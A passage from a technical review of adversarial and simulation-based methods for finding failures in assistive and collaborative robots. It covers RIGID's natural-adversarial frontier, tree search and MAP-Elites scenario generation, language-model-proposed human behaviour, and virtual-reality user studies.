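| $\lambda$, first round | 0.00001 | 0.00016 | 0.0025 | 0.040 | 0.63 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| $\lambda$, second round | 0.0025 | 0.0076 | 0.023 | 0.069 | 0.21 | 0.63 |

The widest difference is at 0.040, where the lower neighbour has a naturalness of 0.10 and the upper one 0.80. The second round therefore spreads its six values between 0.0025 and 0.63. The procedure uses only naturalness, so it wouldn't sample more finely between two policies that look equally natural but do very different amounts of damage.

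### Set-up and cost

He and colleagues simplified the itch-scratching task so that the itch is always in the middle of either the forearm or the upper arm. They created the person in the reference set by co-optimising that person with a robot. They then trained a new robot for this person, mostly by having it imitate the original robot, and attacked the new robot.

| Stage | Settings |
|---|---|
| Co-optimising the first pair | 400 iterations of 19,200 time steps |
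| Training the robot under test | 240 iterations of 9,600 steps; four-layer network, 100 units wide; learning rate 0.00005; imitation weighted 1 and reward 0.1 |
| Reference set | 40 attempts of 100 steps, about 10 minutes of interaction |
| Training one adversarial human | 120 iterations of 4,800 steps; about 12 CPU core hours |
| Tracing one curve | 6 values of $\lambda$ × 3 rounds × 3 random seeds = 54 training runs; 648 CPU core hours |

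The paper gives the robot's discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count, as 0.09. A reward two steps away would then count for less than 1% of its value, so 0.09 is presumably a misprint for something like 0.99.

One curve would take about ten hours on a machine with 64 processor cores. This is manageable for a single robot but tedious for a developer who wants a new curve after every change. The runs within a round of refinement can go in parallel, but each round has to wait for the previous one. He and colleagues suggest fine-tuning one adversary for every $\lambda$ instead of training each from scratch.

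Faster simulators could help more. Hinckeldey and colleagues report that training in Assistax on a single graphics processor runs up to 25 times as fast as in comparable simulators that use ordinary processors. If RIGID gained as much, the ten hours would shrink to about 25 minutes. But that speed depends on running very many attempts at once, so RIGID's small batches might not benefit fully.

### Reading the two axes

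Each trained human policy is one point on a plot. The horizontal axis shows naturalness, from 0 to 1, which is the share of the adversary's behaviour that the discriminator scores below zero and so classifies as reference behaviour.

The 4-to-1 weighting makes the top of this scale reachable. A perfect copy of the reference behaviour has an ideal score of −0.6 throughout, so all of it counts as natural. With equal weights its ideal score would be exactly zero, and whether it counted as natural would depend on noise in each case. A naturalness of 0.4 can mean something quite different in another study. In Ban and colleagues' results, the most realistic simulated people got an average discriminator score of 0.384, where 0.5 would mean that an ideal classifier could not tell them from the recordings. Simulated people trained without any reference motion scored about 0.002.

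Even within one study, scores from different discriminators are not strictly comparable. RIGID trains the discriminator along with the policy, so each $\lambda$ can produce a different discriminator. A careful tester would rescore all the policies with a single discriminator before plotting them.

The vertical axis shows adversarialness, which is the robot's negative reward rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

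$$\text{adversarialness} = \frac{-J - 200}{1400 - 200}, \quad \text{cut off at 0 and 1}$$

A total reward of −200 gives 0, −800 gives 0.5, and −1,400 or worse gives 1. He et al. chose this range by acting out motions in virtual reality, both natural ones and ones that caused failures. The cut-off hides how bad the worst failures are, since −1,400 and −5,000 both give 1.

A policy is on the natural-adversarial frontier if no other policy is at least as good on both axes and better on one. The area under the curve joining these policies (AUC) summarises the frontier in one number. A lower AUC means a more robust robot, and one of the ordinarily trained robots scored 0.630. For an ideal robot, the curve drops sharply because the robot fails only when the person behaves very unnaturally.

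The AUC depends on the chosen reward range. If the upper end had been 2,000 instead of 1,400, a reward of −1,400 would score 0.67 instead of 1, and the same robot would appear more robust. AUCs are therefore comparable only between robots tested with the same task, reward range and discriminator.

### A worked example with two robots

Suppose a tester has four human policies for each of two robots. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity the same four behaviours appear for both robots.

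| Human policy | Naturalness | Adversarialness, robot A | Adversarialness, robot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides the arm | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Waves the arm about | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Jerks the arm slightly | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Holds the arm out | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

For robot A, every policy except waving is on the frontier. Waving is not, because the slight jerk is both more natural and more damaging. For robot B, all four policies are on the frontier, because the more natural a policy is, the less damage it does.

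If we use $1 - \text{naturalness}$ in place of the divergence, the search picks the policy with the highest value of adversarialness $- \lambda\,(1 - \text{naturalness})$. For robot A with $\lambda = 1$, hiding the arm scores $1.0 - 1 = 0$, waving scores $0.5 - 0.4 = 0.1$, the jerk scores $0.6 - 0.2 = 0.4$, and holding still scores $0.1$, so the search picks the jerk.

| $\lambda$ | Selected for robot A | Selected for robot B |
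|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hides the arm | Hides the arm |
| 0.3 | Hides the arm | Waves the arm about |
| 1 | Jerks the arm slightly | Waves the arm about |
| 3 | Holds the arm out | Holds the arm out |

No value of $\lambda$ selects the slight jerk for robot B, although the jerk is on the frontier. It lies in a dent in the curve, below the straight line from waving to holding still, and a fixed penalty per unit of divergence selects only points that no such line passes above. A person who waved in half the attempts and held still in the other half would have a naturalness of 0.8 and an adversarialness of 0.5, which is better on average than the jerk. But that mixture doesn't show a developer what happens when someone jerks. Sweeping $\lambda$ can therefore miss such failures unless an imperfectly trained run happens to land on one.

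Joining the points with straight lines, the areas are

$$\text{A: } 0.8 \times \tfrac{1.0+0.6}{2} + 0.2 \times \tfrac{0.6+0.1}{2} = 0.64 + 0.07 = 0.71$$

$$\text{B: } 0.6 \times \tfrac{1.0+0.9}{2} + 0.2 \times \tfrac{0.9+0.2}{2} + 0.2 \times \tfrac{0.2+0.1}{2} = 0.57 + 0.11 + 0.03 = 0.71$$

The two robots have the same AUC, but most people would much prefer to have robot B scratch them. At a naturalness of 0.8, robot A's adversarialness is 0.6 (a total reward of −920), while robot B's is 0.2 (a total reward of −440). Robot B's AUC is as high as robot A's only because it fails badly with people who wave their arms about.

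He and colleagues warn that the full curve is still necessary, because a robot with a low AUC may still behave unsafely in response to isolated human policies. A tester can also report the adversarialness at a few fixed levels of naturalness, or the area above a chosen level. For naturalness of 0.8 and above, that area is 0.07 for robot A and 0.03 for robot B. The left-hand side of the curve is of little use to a buyer, since every robot fails with someone who hides the arm.

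### The failures RIGID found

For the robots trained in the ordinary way, He and colleagues found "abundant failure cases" at naturalness values between 0.4 and 0.8. The failures include contact with body parts the robot should not touch, such as the head. In the curve on the project page, the natural failures cluster at the top middle, where the damage is close to its maximum.

How worrying this is depends on how we interpret scores in the middle of the naturalness scale. At a naturalness of 0.5, the discriminator attributes half of the person's behaviour to the adversary. "Natural" also means natural for one simulated person, who had learned to hold the arm in whatever way suited one robot. A real patient's ordinary movement could score near zero, and a movement that scores 0.8 might be one no patient makes. These results show that the robots fail easily close to their training conditions,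 which is important, but they don't give a failure rate for a care home.

Itch scratching appears to be the only task with a published frontier of this kind. Later work on simulated patients addresses related problems. Osa and Harada (2024) learn varied care-receiver responses in Assistive Gym, including for feeding, and use them in adversarial training to make the caregiver robot more robust. Ban and colleagues use a discriminator to make a simulated patient cooperate realistically, rather than to look for failures. Their paper shares an author with RIGID but doesn't cite it.

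### Applying the method to a new task

He and colleagues recommend four steps:

1. Choose the features that define naturalness.
2. Choose the size of the reference set by enlarging it step by step and checking how the discriminator scores behaviour from outside it. About 4,000 time steps were enough for itch scratching.
3. Train one adversary with $\lambda$ at zero, to confirm that the search can find a failure at all, and one with $\lambda$ at infinity, which is to say on naturalness alone, to confirm that it can imitate the reference set.
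4. Run the full sweep and plot the curve.

The third step is an easy way to catch a broken set-up. If an adversary with $\lambda$ at zero finds no failure, the more likely explanations are too little training, a reward too sparse to learn from, or a simulated body that can't make the necessary movement. The tester shouldn't conclude that the robot is robust, because a person can always hide an arm.

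A collapsed discriminator is harder to notice. It may learn to separate the two sources perfectly early in training, so that every policy scores near zero for naturalness and raising $\lambda$ changes nothing. It may also accept almost everything, so that even flailing scores as natural. He and colleagues checked their discriminator by adding increasing amounts of noise to the reference attempts. A working discriminator accepts the clean attempts and rejects more attempts as the noise grows.

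Results can also vary between random seeds. He et al. list the randomness of the curve as a limitation, and they keep separate histories for three seeds. A serious failure found with only one seed still counts, because the robot did fail in the simulator. But the variation shows that the search is unreliable and has probably missed other failures. A tester should publish the curve for each seed next to the combined one, because a difference in AUC between two robots means little if it is smaller than the difference between seeds.

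### Why the curve is a lower bound

Every point on the curve is a human policy that someone trained and ran, so the robot is at least as vulnerable as the curve shows. The true frontier, which contains the most damaging policy at each level of naturalness, can lie above the measured curve but not below it, apart from measurement error. A low AUC can therefore mean that the robot is robust or that the search was weak, and we can't tell which from the curve alone. In a small virtual reality study, neither ordinary users nor an expert found anything outside the curve, which is encouraging, but many possible behaviours remain untested.

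For the same reason, comparing two robots is fair only if both face the same amount of searching. A developer could make a robot look better by stopping after 20 runs instead of 54. Measurement error makes a robot look worse, because the curve follows the outermost of many noisy points and some of those will be there by luck. It is therefore worth rerunning the frontier policies on new attempts before calculating the AUC.

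### Odd timing

Because RIGID's discriminator has no memory, it can't distinguish a natural rhythm from an unnatural one, such as offering and withdrawing the arm three times in two seconds. According to He et al., the failures they found therefore depend mostly on the person's state rather than on the order of events. The adversary also isn't rewarded for timing typical of real people.

Giving the discriminator several moments at once would address this. Ban and colleagues' version judges pairs of successive body states, so it can detect an implausible speed but not a strange sequence of offers and withdrawals. *PhysHSI* (2025), which teaches humanoid robots to handle objects in a lifelike way, uses longer clips of motion and the object's position, which helps its discriminator distinguish approaching from carrying. He and colleagues expect a discriminator with memory to uncover subtler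 failures but make the adversary harder to train. It would presumably also need more than ten minutes of reference data, since there are far more possible sequences than postures.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

He and colleagues also tried a measure of naturalness that needs no discriminator. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares two sets of examples through a similarity function $k$, which is close to 1 for two similar examples and close to 0 for very different ones. With $x, x'$ drawn from the reference set and $y, y'$ from the adversary, it is

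$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

If the two sets are alike, the three averages are equal and the total is zero. If the adversary moves differently, the last average falls and the total rises. This measure involves no training that could collapse, but the tester must choose how quickly similarity fades with distance.

He and colleagues replaced the divergence with MMD, repeated the search on the same robots, and plotted the resulting policies on the original axes. In some cases MMD was worse than the discriminator at finding policies that were both natural and damaging, but it also found failures that the discriminator had missed. The comparison somewhat favors the discriminator, because the MMD policies were scored on a scale they hadn't been trained for. They suggest that combining several measures may work better than using any one. Since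 either search can only add points to the plot, a tester who can run both should draw the frontier around all the points.

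## Other ways to search for behaviour that causes failures

Testers may want an alternative to RIGID, which trains a new neural network for every trade-off between natural and damaging behaviour. The 54 training runs behind one curve add up to about 311,000 simulated attempts. The training also doesn't work with a sparse reward, such as one given only for a hard blow to the face. And a developer who has to repair the robot may find a list of the different ways it fails more useful than a curve.

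Other methods describe the simulated person's behaviour with a few actions or numbers, such as how far the arm moves and when, instead of training a policy. They run the simulation, score the attempt, and use the score to choose what to try next. This takes far fewer attempts, but the simulated person mostly follows a plan, whereas a trained policy can react to whatever the robot does.

### Virtual workers who look for hazards

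Before 2021, engineers used such searches mainly to test self-driving cars and aerospace systems. In *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021) applied one to factories. They put a simulated worker into models of industrial robot cells and rewarded it for dangerous collisions. They had proposed the idea a year earlier. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of robot software testing, cites their work for treating hazard analysis as a search problem.

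The worker has six ways of walking or standing still and six postures, which gives 36 combined actions. Each attempt consists of eight 0.2-second actions, so there are $36^8$, or about 2.8 trillion, possible sequences. Adding arm movements would multiply that number, so instead, whenever the robot is close, the program checks whether an arm with human joint limits could touch it, including by reaching around a barrier.

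The search method is *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds up a tree of action sequences:

1. Every attempt starts from the same situation and follows the tree, where each branch is an action.
2. At each point, the algorithm either tries a new action or repeats one that has earned a high reward, with a bonus for actions it has rarely tried.
3. Once it reaches a situation it has not seen before, it picks the remaining actions at random.
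4. The attempt ends with an unsafe collision or after eight actions. The algorithm then updates its estimate of the value of every action it took.

A collision is unsafe if its estimated force $F$ exceeds $F_{\max}$, the limit in ISO/TS 15066 for that part of the body. Such collisions are rare, so Huck and colleagues also give partial credit for near misses, using a danger level $c$:

$$c = \begin{cases} F/F_{\max} & \text{if the robot touches the worker} \\ \min\big(e^{-d}\,F'/F_{\max},\ 1\big) & \text{if they are within 1.5 metres} \\ 0.01 & \text{if they are further apart or a barrier separates them} \end{cases}$$

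Here $d$ is the distance in metres and $F'$ is the force that would result if the nearest parts collided. An attempt that ends safely earns $-1/c$, so it loses 100 points if it finishes far from the robot, but only about 1.6 if it finishes half a metre from an arm that could hit with exactly the maximum force.

People who had not worked on the method designed six workplaces, each with a deliberate flaw. The table gives the average number of attempts needed to find the hazard, over ten runs of at most 320 attempts each, and the number of runs that missed it.

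| Workplace and flaw | Tree search | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| An opening in the barrier is too close to the robot | 16 (0 missed) | 37 (0 missed) |
| The worker can walk around a mat that stops the robot | 132 (1 missed) | 203 (4 missed) |
| The reduced speed is safe for the arms but not for the head | 83 (0 missed) | 116 (1 missed) |
| The robot stops too slowly when someone enters | 15 (0 missed) | 29 (0 missed) |
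| Stepping into one robot's zone leaves the other running | 69 (0 missed) | 174 (2 missed) |
| The speed limit ignores the weight of the part being carried | 25 (0 missed) | 71 (0 missed) |

The number of attempts varied so much between runs that most of these differences would be weak evidence by themselves, but tree search was faster in all six workplaces. In its one miss, the worker found a way to reach around the fence and touch the robot gently, and the search kept returning to that harmless contact instead of looking for a harder one. The method can also find the same hazard repeatedly, which is a drawback for anyone who wants a varied list.

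### Preferring mistakes that depart little from the plan

The worker in those tests could wander anywhere, whether or not a real worker would. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021), in *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation*, started instead from the steps of the worker's job. In their example, a worker walks to a storage station, picks up a part, waits for a driverless vehicle to pass, walks back, puts the part down in front of a robot arm and waits again.

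Four possible actions over six steps give 4,096 sequences. Most are impossible, because a person cannot put down a part before picking it up. A simple model of the workflow rules these out and leaves 266.

The search then favours sequences close to the expected one. Huck and colleagues measure closeness by the fewest basic errors needed to turn the expected sequence into the one under test. The basic errors are adding an action, leaving one out, replacing one, and swapping two neighbouring actions. For example, putting the part down after the final wait instead of before it counts as one error.

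In the first phase, the program simulates the sequences at normal walking speed with the part in its usual place, starting with those that contain the fewest errors. In the second phase, it takes the riskiest of these and adjusts the walking speed and the part's position to raise the risk further. The risk is zero while the robot moves slowly, rises as a fast robot gets closer, and exceeds 1 on contact. The program scores each attempt by its highest risk, so a near miss halfway through still counts.

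The table shows the average number of hazardous sequences found in ten tests, with the average number of errors in brackets. All three methods used only the 266 possible sequences.

| How the search chose what to simulate | 500 simulations | 300 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 26.7 (3.1) | 17.2 (3.0) |
| Riskiest sequences first | 34.0 (3.2) | 16.9 (2.6) |
| Chance proportional to risk | 23.7 (3.0) | 11.9 (2.7) |

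With 500 simulations, the first phase could cover all 266 sequences, so their order made no difference and the gain came from concentrating on the risky ones. With 300 simulations, the first phase covered only the 180 sequences with the fewest errors. The search then found no more hazards than random choice did, but the mistakes that led to them were smaller and presumably more likely to happen.

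This kind of constraint suits care tasks whose steps have a fixed order. A person who lifts an arm before the sleeve arrives has made one error, and we can see that this is plausible without measuring divergence from a reference set. But counting errors treats them all as equally likely, and a spasm isn't a missed step. The risk measure would also need to change, because a slow robot can still crush a hand against a bed rail.

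### How MAP-Elites builds a varied collection

Some failures happen only when a person does something unusual in an unusual room. Nikolaidis (2024), in *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, imagines a robot that puts a pot back on the stove after the user has emptied it. The robot works well in a study. Then a family installs it in a kitchen where the stove is far from the sink, and one day somebody forgets to empty the pot. The robot stretches out with the heavy pot, reaches the limit of its strength and drops the boiling water.

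*Quality-diversity search* looks for many such failures of different kinds. In its best-known form, an algorithm called MAP-Elites, it works like this:

1. The tester chooses two or more features that should vary, such as how erratic the user is and how cluttered the room is, and divides their ranges into a grid.
2. The algorithm generates some behaviours and rooms at random and simulates them. It files each attempt in the grid cell that matches what happened.
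3. It picks a filled cell at random, copies the behaviour and room stored there, and changes the copy slightly. This step is called *mutation*.
4. It simulates the changed copy and finds its cell, which may be a different one.
5. If that cell is empty, or holds a milder failure, the new attempt takes the place.
6. The algorithm repeats steps 3 to 5, usually thousands of times.

Each cell ends up with the worst failure found for that kind of behaviour. A severe failure in one cell can't displace a milder one elsewhere, so the search doesn't settle on a single weakness. Mild failures are also useful starting points, because a small change to one may produce a severe failure in a neighbouring cell.

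Picking cells at random is hard to improve on, though it looks wasteful. In *From Admission to Retention*, Calamita, Mendicini and colleagues (2026) tried favouring the entries whose offspring seemed most likely to last. On a simulated arm and two walking tasks, a moderate preference for these entries did no better than random choice, and a strong preference did worse.

### Sharing control of a robot arm

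*A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2021) used MAP-Elites to test a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. The robot guesses which bottle on the table the person wants and helps move towards it. The search varied the bottles' positions and shifted five points on the user's path sideways by up to 5 cm. The score was the time taken to reach the right bottle, capped at 10 seconds.

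The researchers wanted to know how unsteady a user could be, and how close together the bottles could be, before the robot failed. They didn't look for the worst possible user, who pushes the joystick the wrong way, because such a user is easy to find and unlikely to exist.

They compared MAP-Elites with random sampling and with CMA-ES, a standard method for finding a single best solution, running 10,000 simulations with each. The table shows the share of cells each method filled, with the total score of all cells (the *QD-score*) in brackets.

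| Features of the grid | Random | CMA-ES | MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between two bottles; how rational the user appears | 22% (3,464) | 25% (4,540) | 63% (10,128) |
| Distance between two bottles; deviation from a straight path | 48% (7,782) | 39% (7,422) | 63% (11,216) |
| Distance to the nearest of two other bottles; deviation | 42% (7,586) | 35% (7,265) | 57% (11,204) |

Random sampling does badly because it rarely produces extreme cases. The total deviation is the square root of the sum of the five squared displacements. When each displacement is random, the total usually falls near 6.5 cm, in the middle of its range. A nearly perfect user, with a total deviation below 1 cm, appears about once in 19,000 samples.

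When one bottle stood close behind the other, the robot stopped at the nearer one and never reached the one behind, even though the simulated user steered almost perfectly. Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced the failure to the robot's cost function, which made it overconfident about any object it came near. The simulated user also pushed the joystick more gently as the arm approached each point on the path, so the robot's own movement cancelled the user's. A real user could free the arm, but only by pushing the joystick as hard as possible against the robot's movement.

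They also tested a simpler controller that averages the user's command with the robot's. It hit an obstacle when the user steered around one side and the robot around the other, although either path alone was safe. They reproduced some of the failures on a real arm with a real joystick. They did little to make the simulated user realistic beyond limiting the size of the displacements, and left that to later work.

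### Predicting the outcome to save simulations

Running ten thousand simulations is practical when each covers a few seconds, but not when a task takes minutes. Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023), in *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, therefore trained a neural network to predict the result of a simulation. The network takes the layout of the objects and the settings of the simulated person, and predicts where the human and the robot will spend their time. It then uses that prediction to estimate how long the task will take and which cell the attempt belongs in.

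The search first fills a provisional grid using only these predictions. It then simulates a selection of the entries, records the true results in the real grid, and retrains the network on them. The predictions don't have to be very accurate. Only 2–4% landed in exactly the right cell, but most were close enough to give a varied selection.

Bhatt and colleagues tested two versions, one of which also uses the network's gradients to estimate which changes would make a failure worse. They repeated the joystick test and added a task in which a person labels three packages while a robot arm stamps them. CMA-MAE is a newer relative of MAP-Elites that directs its mutations towards changes that improve the grid. The figures are QD-scores after 10,000 simulations and can be compared only within a column.

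| Method | Joystick | Packages, first grid | Packages, second grid | Packages, first grid, with the person's speed and rationality varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9,647 | 62,377 | 13,856 | 65,514 |
| MAP-Elites | 11,758 | 67,731 | 18,435 | 81,006 |
| CMA-MAE | 17,972 | 87,400 | 15,612 | 120,687 |
| Learned prediction | 21,043 | 112,962 | 18,734 | 120,790 |
| Learned prediction with gradients | 21,400 | 106,875 | 19,262 | 106,573 |

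Based on these figures, MAP-Elites is no longer the best choice for most tasks. The network reduced the number of simulations in both tasks but saved time only in the package task, where one attempt lasts a couple of minutes. In the joystick task, its extra computation took longer than the simulations it avoided. It probably wouldn't save time for itch scratching in a simulator as fast as Assistax.

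The last column matters most for adversarial human behaviour because it covers searches that could change the person as well as the objects. In these searches, learned prediction had no advantage over CMA-MAE. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that small changes in a person's speed or rationality affect the outcome more than moving a package does, which makes the outcome harder to predict. They limited the search so that it couldn't make the person unrealistically slow or irrational, and it found much the same kinds of failures as before.

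The joystick test also showed that a safe-looking cell can still contain failures. In the earlier study, the robot seemed to do well when the bottles were far apart and the user was nearly perfect, but the new methods found failures under those conditions.

To check that the failures weren't artefacts of the simulator, the researchers recreated four package scenarios with a real robot arm and a person who copied the simulated movements. In one, the robot detected too late that the person was heading for the same package, and had to go back to another. In another, it predicted the person's goal correctly but came close to its joint limits and had to plan a new route. These trials show that the robot fails if somebody moves in this way, but not how often anybody would. Bhatt and colleagues think a study with people moving freely would need very many participants to observe such rare cases.

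### What a grid would show about dressing

Bhatt and colleagues outline a version for assistive feeding, in which the grid would cover variables such as how far the user can lean towards the spoon, but they didn't run it. Dressing would work similarly. Suppose a robot pulls a sleeve onto a person's arm, and the person moves the arm once. The search varies the direction, distance, speed and timing of that movement, within limits measured in patients. Each cell keeps the attempt that produced the highest force on the arm. The forces below are invented and given in newtons.

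| Size of arm movement | Before the hand enters the sleeve | Forearm in the sleeve | Elbow at the opening | Sleeve near the shoulder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 cm | 2 | 6 | 48 | 5 |
| 5–15 cm | 4 | 14 | 62 | 9 |
| 15–30 cm | 9 | 31 | 70 | 18 |
| Over 30 cm | 35 | 66 | (empty) | 24 |

The problem is the elbow. A 4 cm movement at that moment can produce more force than a 25 cm movement at any other, so the developer should look at how the robot handles the elbow before trying to make it cope with bigger movements.

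A natural-adversarial frontier would show only that some fairly natural behaviour causes a high force. The developer would have to replay the attempts to find out what the person did. The 66-newton failure with the forearm in the sleeve would probably not appear on the frontier, because a smaller and presumably more natural movement at the elbow causes a higher force, but the two failures may need different repairs.

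The empty cell in the grid may mean that the sleeve prevents such a large movement, or only that the search didn't reach that cell. The table also doesn't show how likely any of these movements is. A tester could make naturalness one of the axes, scored by a discriminator that is trained beforehand and then kept fixed. Each cell would then keep the worst failure at its level of naturalness, including failures where the frontier curves inward, which no value of RIGID's weight $\lambda$ would select.

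Nikolaidis warns that adding axes quickly increases the computation needed. Four axes with ten divisions each make 10,000 cells, as many as the simulations run in these studies. As with the frontier, some stored failures may be flukes, so the tester should rerun each one several times and average the results.

### Language models that propose human behaviour

Someone still has to decide what the simulated person might do, and since 2024 researchers have used language models for part of this work. *SocRATES* (2024), a system for testing robots that move among pedestrians, gives a language model a description of the place, the robot's task and the simulated people's abilities (for example, they can walk but can't handle objects). The model then writes a scene, the people's behaviour and the behaviour expected of the robot.

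*Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents RVSG, a system that tests a wheeled warehouse robot in simulation. It prompts GPT-4.1, a model that accepts images as well as text, to try to make the robot break its safety requirements. The model uses a labelled map to invent a situation, give two workers their tasks and choose their routes. After each simulation, it receives the results and revises the routes.

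On all five test routes, the robot came closer to obstacles and people and was responsible for more collisions when the model had this feedback than when the same model worked without feedback or a memory of earlier attempts. On the worst route, the average number of such collisions rose from 0.7 to 8.0.

Wu and colleagues try to keep the behaviour realistic in three ways. The tasks have to suit the site, the model checks that each route is possible and matches the written description, and an established pedestrian simulator controls how the workers walk and avoid one another. None of this shows that real warehouse workers behave that way. The descriptions became more varied in all 15 combinations of route and requirement, but the movements became more varied in only seven, and in none of the five collision tests. A tester who wants a varied list should therefore compare the movements rather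 than the descriptions.

*GenPHRI* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest system for physical contact. It used language models to create 50 scenes in which a robot bathes, scratches, massages or otherwise touches a person. One model proposes the person's posture, another criticises it, and the simulator rejects whatever is physically impossible. The same process places the robot and plans its motion. The critic's task description stays fixed, so the system can't make a bad proposal acceptable by relaxing the task. Every scene had at least one proposal rejected. In a test on one bathing task, the version without critics produced no usable robot motion.

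GenPHRI creates ordinary scenes and doesn't search for failures, but a trial with 12 people showed a weakness in its simulated movements that matters for such a search. In simulation, the robot reached 92% of its targets on the forearm, whether or not the arm moved partway through. With real people, it reached 79% when they kept still and 63% when they moved the arm as far as they chose. The simulated arm had a believable posture, but it moved only 2–3 cm, which made the test too easy.

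Wang and colleagues suggest more realistic human motion as one remedy. To search for failures, a tester could use a language model to propose kinds of events, such as a person turning to greet a visitor with one arm halfway through a sleeve. A quality-diversity search could then vary the size and timing of the movement within limits measured in patients.

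## Checking the results with real people

Because an adversarial search runs in a simulator, it may miss failures that real people cause, and the behaviour it labels natural may not look natural to people. He et al. checked for both problems. They call a natural-adversarial frontier *exhaustive* if it encloses every failure a person can produce, and *faithful* if people agree with its naturalness scores.

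### Eight novices and one expert

To test exhaustiveness, He and colleagues recruited eight novices who had never interacted with the robot in virtual reality. Each wore a headset and used a hand controller to move the virtual arm. The researchers explained the task, showed the novices three successful attempts by the simulated person, and asked them to do something similar "in their own ways". Then an expert, one of the authors, tried to make the robot collide with them.

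The researchers scored all these movements for naturalness and adversarialness and plotted them against the frontiers of two ordinarily trained robots. Every point lay below the frontier, meaning that for each movement a person made, the search had already found one that was at least as natural and lowered the robot's reward further. The expert also found it easier to break the robot with the larger area under its frontier.

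This is encouraging, but a frontier that missed some behaviour could still pass the test fairly easily. If 20% of users would move in a way that defeats the robot and that the search had missed, the chance that none of them would be among eight novices is $0.8^8 \approx 17\%$. These novices were also less likely than most users to move unexpectedly, because they had just watched the reference behaviour and were trying to copy it.

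The expert was one person with a headset, while the 54 training runs behind one frontier amount to about 54 days of simulated interaction. It would have been alarming if the expert had outperformed the search. The two also had different targets, since the expert was looking for collisions and the search was for low reward.

The scoring also makes human movements less likely to land above the frontier. Adversarialness can't exceed 1, so no movement can land above the frontier where it has already reached 1. And if the discriminator scores a real person's unfamiliar posture as unnatural, the point moves left, where the frontier is usually higher.

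A point beneath the curve also doesn't mean that the search found the same failure. Suppose a user made the robot press on their neck, with a naturalness of 0.5 and an adversarialness of 0.6. That point would lie beneath a search result of 0.5 and 0.9 in which the robot flails at the person's head. From the search, the developer would know about the flailing but not about the pressure on the neck. The test therefore supports the claim that the search finds failures as bad as the ones people cause, but not that it finds all of them.

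A random guess would have ranked the two robots correctly half the time. Five robots can be ranked in 120 orders, so correctly predicting their order would be much stronger evidence.

### Whether the behaviour looks natural

He and colleagues ran three studies in which novices judged recorded behaviour.

| Raters | What they compared | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | A movement from the search and one from a virtual-reality user, with similar naturalness scores | Which was closer to the reference behaviour | No large difference |
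| 5 | 30 pairs with similar naturalness but adversarialness more than 0.3 apart | How well the robot scratched and how much danger it caused | Higher adversarialness looked more dangerous |
| 5 | 30 pairs with similar adversarialness but naturalness more than 0.3 apart | How closely each resembled the reference behaviour | Higher naturalness looked more natural |

The two smaller studies show that the direction of the axes is correct, but not that people can perceive small differences along them, since a gap of 0.3 in adversarialness is already 360 points of reward.

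The study with 15 raters is harder to interpret, because raters who couldn't tell the movements apart and guessed would also have shown no preference. The raters saw a full reference attempt, but only one still image from each of the two movements they were comparing. A still image can't show a jerk, and a small jerk of the arm was among the most worrying behaviours the search found.

All three studies still used the simulated person as the standard of comparison. Nobody asked the raters whether a patient might move that way, and novices could hardly have answered. An occupational therapist or an experienced carer could, and showing them the same recordings as video would take little effort.

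The virtual-reality users also felt no contact, so the study could not show what happens after the first blow, when a startled person pulls away and the robot has to respond.

### Ordinary bodies that defeat a trained robot

People can expose a robot's failures without trying to. *Assistive VR Gym* (Erickson, Gu and Kemp, 2020) describes the virtual-reality software that He and colleagues later used. The headset sets the position of the virtual person's head and waist, and two hand controllers set the positions of the hands. The software then calculates the arm's joint angles, so the virtual elbow may be slightly out of place.

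Researchers trained robots for four tasks using only simulated people who held still. When members of the laboratory tried the robots, some of them moved away from the person they were supposed to help. The main cause was that real people slouch and vary in height, while the simulated men all had one torso height, the simulated women all had another, and none of them bent at the waist.

Erickson and colleagues then trained a revised set of robots with torso heights that varied over a 20 cm range and waist joints that started up to 10 degrees off centre. In simulation, the revised robots did about as well as the originals, so the simulated results did not predict how differently the two sets would do with people.

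For the formal study, the researchers recruited eight able-bodied adults aged 19 to 24. Each took part in 16 trials of 20 seconds, one for every combination of task, robot and version. The researchers told the participants the goal of each task but not how to move. The table gives average task success.

| Task and robot | Original, simulated people | Original, real people | Revised, real people |
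|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding, PR2 | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Feeding, Jaco | 75% | 63% | 45% |
| Drinking, PR2 | 59% | 75% | 75% |
| Drinking, Jaco | 32% | 0% | 42% |
| Scratching, PR2 | 35% | 25% | 45% |
| Scratching, Jaco | 48% | 0% | 62% |
| Bathing, PR2 | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Bathing, Jaco | 28% | 0% | 0% |

The participants also rated the robots from 1 to 7. On average, they disagreed that the original robots had helped them and agreed that the revised ones had, and their ratings of comfort and safety rose significantly. Yet neither revised robot ever succeeded at bathing, even though success required wiping away only 30% of the markers on the arm, and the Jaco became worse at feeding. Neither problem showed in the average ratings because they combined all the tasks.

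These failures came from the size and posture of people who were cooperating. The search by He and colleagues would have missed the failures caused by height, because it varies how a simulated person moves but not how tall they are. A tester should therefore vary the body as well as the behaviour. Participants' torso heights in this study ranged from 51 to 58 cm, a small part of the possible range. Erickson and colleagues also note that they assume the person is collaborative, and they leave uncooperative or adversarial movement to later research.

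### Dressing people who move their arms

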